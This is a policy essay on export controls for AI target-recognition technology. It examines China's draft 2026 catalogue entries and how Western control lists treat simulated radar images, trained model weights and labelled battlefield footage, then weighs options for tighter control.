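China prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more, according to the translation in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). On October 16, 2026, the government proposed adding 40 entries to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

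The public could comment until November 15. Exporters already have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

*两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) describes China's proposed ban on exporting high-performance AI agents that are "specially or mainly" for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. This is the draft's closest entry to target recognition. "Mainly" is wider than "specially designed" because it can cover a general program that ends up being used mostly by militaries. A program that plans a search, picks targets and steers the aircraft might be an agent, but a classifier that only labels vehicles hardly is. China licenses arms exports under separate rules, so the draft matters most for technology that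 isn't yet part of a weapon.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists another proposed ban, on the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The training data would determine whether a model is controlled, an approach the Western lists don't take. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported in July that officials were considering controls on training data itself, but the October announcement has no separate heading for it.

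The draft's controls also depend on how a foreign customer uses a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers a restricted model installed abroad but not one that customers reach through a programming interface. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. A drone's onboard computer is also a user's device, and the drone needs a lightweight model once jamming cuts its link, so an exemption that is sensible for most products leaves a gap for drones. The ban on defence agents may close that gap if officials treat the drone's software as an agent.

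Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, and new open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. China and the United States have much the same rule on this point.

### Six items

These are the likeliest results for six things a developer might use or make:

| Item | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Free 3D model of a tank | Uncontrolled | Someone built it from secret factory drawings |
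| Radar images simulated from it | Uncontrolled if published or made for general research | A company made them privately for a particular weapon |
| The same images corrected with secret measurements | Military | The correction reveals nothing about the vehicle, and officials clear the images for release |
| Game engine | Uncontrolled | A company modifies it for a military simulator, or the buyer faces an end-use restriction |
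| Trained model weights | Military if made for a weapon | They are the general weights of a published civilian model |
| Labelled battlefield footage shared with allied firms | Usually military | The footage is already public and the labels are general |

A free 3D model that a hobbyist made from photographs is the easiest case, because anyone can download it and its outline isn't secret. A model built from the manufacturer's drawings would look similar on screen, but it could contain the thickness and angle of armour plates, and uploading it wouldn't make that information lawful to share.

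Radar images simulated from the free model are harder to classify under export rules. If a university publishes them, they are public information. If a contractor makes the same images for one customer's loitering munition and keeps them private, they may be information required to develop a weapon, which would make them technical data in American law and possibly ML22 technology in Europe. The contractor could argue that images anyone could generate aren't "peculiarly responsible" for anything. That argument is good under the Wassenaar wording but weaker under the American arms rules, where the test is whether the weapon's development requires the information. A careful exporter would ask the authorities before sending the files.

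Using secret measurements to correct synthetic images can change whether the images are controlled, because they can reveal those measurements. Suppose the free model gives a tank's front a radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, of 10 square metres, while a secret measurement gives 4. Someone with the free model could calculate the first figure, estimate the second from the corrected images, and compare them to learn how well the tank's coating works. In the United States, classified information about a weapon is technical data in any case. A correction that changed only the soil under the tank would reveal nothing about the coating, but officials, not the developer, would have to decide whether a correction was that limited.

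The game engine is an uncontrolled civilian product, even when an army buys it. ML14 covers image generators for military simulators if they are specially designed or modified for military use. A company that adds a working model of a tank's gunsight to the engine to train crews has made a military product, but the engine itself remains uncontrolled.

Model weights are hard to classify because the control lists predate them. Wassenaar defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and weights are numbers that a program uses. If they aren't software, they are probably technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department treated the weights of the largest AI models as technology in a rule that it abandoned four months later. The rule covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a classifier small enough for a drone needs. For a classifier trained for an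 attack drone, the distinction matters little, because ML21 would cover the weights as software and ML22 would cover them as technology.

A developer might take the freely available weights of a civilian detector and retrain them for a day on 500 private pictures of air-defence vehicles. Nearly all the computing went into training the civilian detector, but the retrained weights are meant to find military targets. They are better treated as a new item, classified by the developer's purpose in making them. Western rules don't settle whether weights also inherit the control status of their training data. They should, at least if an outsider could recover controlled information from the weights.

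Battlefield footage that an army has posted online is public, but the unedited recording may reveal the camera's range, and labels added by analysts may reveal which target variants they can tell apart. If an army prepares the labelled footage so that allied firms can use it to train weapons, the dataset is probably controlled technology, and sending it to a friendly country is still an export. Since September 2024, American exporters have been able to send many military items to approved users in Britain and Australia without individual licences. That exemption doesn't cover firms in Poland or Ukraine.

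Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies train models on its footage in a protected environment where they can't copy it. This kind of arrangement keeps the footage in the country, but the company still leaves with the trained weights. The weights may be the more valuable export for a government, since a rival could install them the same day but would need weeks to turn footage into a classifier.

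### The case for and against tighter control

One argument for tighter control is that good images of enemy vehicles are hard to get, so a simulator that replaces them may save a rival army years of collecting. A government also can't recall a dataset once it has been copied, though it can stop supplying spare parts for an exported aircraft. Export control lists also cover weapons and crew-training equipment more clearly than the data used to train a weapon's software.

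The strongest objection to controlling these tools is that the ingredients are already public. French researchers reached 86 percent accuracy on a ten-class radar test using free 3D models and one consumer graphics card. Requiring a licence for that kind of simulation would burden law-abiding companies without stopping a foreign army from repeating the work. Controlling the basic method is therefore pointless, but some other controls could still work, because 86 percent accuracy on ten familiar vehicles is far from enough for a dependable weapon and further improvement may need scarce data.

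Tighter controls would hinder some civilian research. The same software that finds launchers in satellite images can count collapsed houses after an earthquake. Under the 2020 rule, an American company with a covered product needed a licence to send it to a rescue agency in Japan. Published software was exempt, so the company could have avoided the licence by publishing the program. A tighter rule with the same exemption would penalise careful sharing with one known partner more than unlimited release. Removing the exemption would leave governments licensing academic papers, and in the United States it would invite a constitutional challenge on free-speech grounds.

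Simulators are also safety tools. To test whether an American classifier mistakes mobile cranes for missile launchers, a British laboratory needs the classifier and images of both vehicles. If a licence took three months, engineers might have retrained the classifier several times before the laboratory could test the first version. The delay would leave weapons less well tested, even though the controls are meant to limit dangerous weapons.

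Supporters of control can fairly reply that a test set showing where a classifier fails would help an enemy build decoys, and that developers can train on test images as easily as test on them. An exemption for anything described as "testing" would therefore be too broad, but an exemption for named laboratories that agree not to pass the files on would protect most of the safety work.

A new control on simulators themselves would do more harm than good. The case for control is stronger for weights trained to find military targets and for data that contains secret measurements. Existing lists probably cover both, but exporters have to infer this from entries written for other items. A sentence in ML21 or ML22 stating that trained weights are covered would remove much of the doubt without restricting anything new. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia could block even this change, and like-minded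 states might have to add the sentence to their own lists.

### Licensing the buyer or the measurement

Governments could instead license by end user. A missile maker would then need a licence for a game engine or radar simulator that a film studio could get without one. The United States already does this with its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American items, including EAR99 ones. The EU could do something similar by extending its military end-use clause from embargoed countries to named weapon makers anywhere, and by stating that the clause covers training data.

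This approach works best for custom work, because a company that builds a dataset of air-defence vehicles to order knows its customer and usually the customer's purpose. Nobody checks who is downloading free files, so the approach works least well there. Buyers can also hide behind other companies. Nvidia modules reached Russian drones despite Western export restrictions, and files are much easier to smuggle than circuit boards.

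The other option is to control only measured signatures, which are calibrated measurements of how a real vehicle reflects radar or gives off heat. Few organisations outside governments and their contractors hold them for current weapons, and a rival can't reproduce them without access to the vehicle. Dual-use lists already cover some of the equipment that measures radar cross-sections, so adding the measurements themselves would be a modest step. Researchers could keep using free models and their own simulators, and developers would have a clear test for any dataset, which is whether anyone used controlled measurements to make or correct it.

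A control on measured signatures would protect radar and infrared signatures far better than a vehicle's ordinary appearance. In the Dutch experiments, a few real photographs helped a detector more than thousands of rendered ones, and anyone at a military parade can take such photographs. The control would therefore barely slow an army that wanted to train cheap, camera-equipped attack drones.
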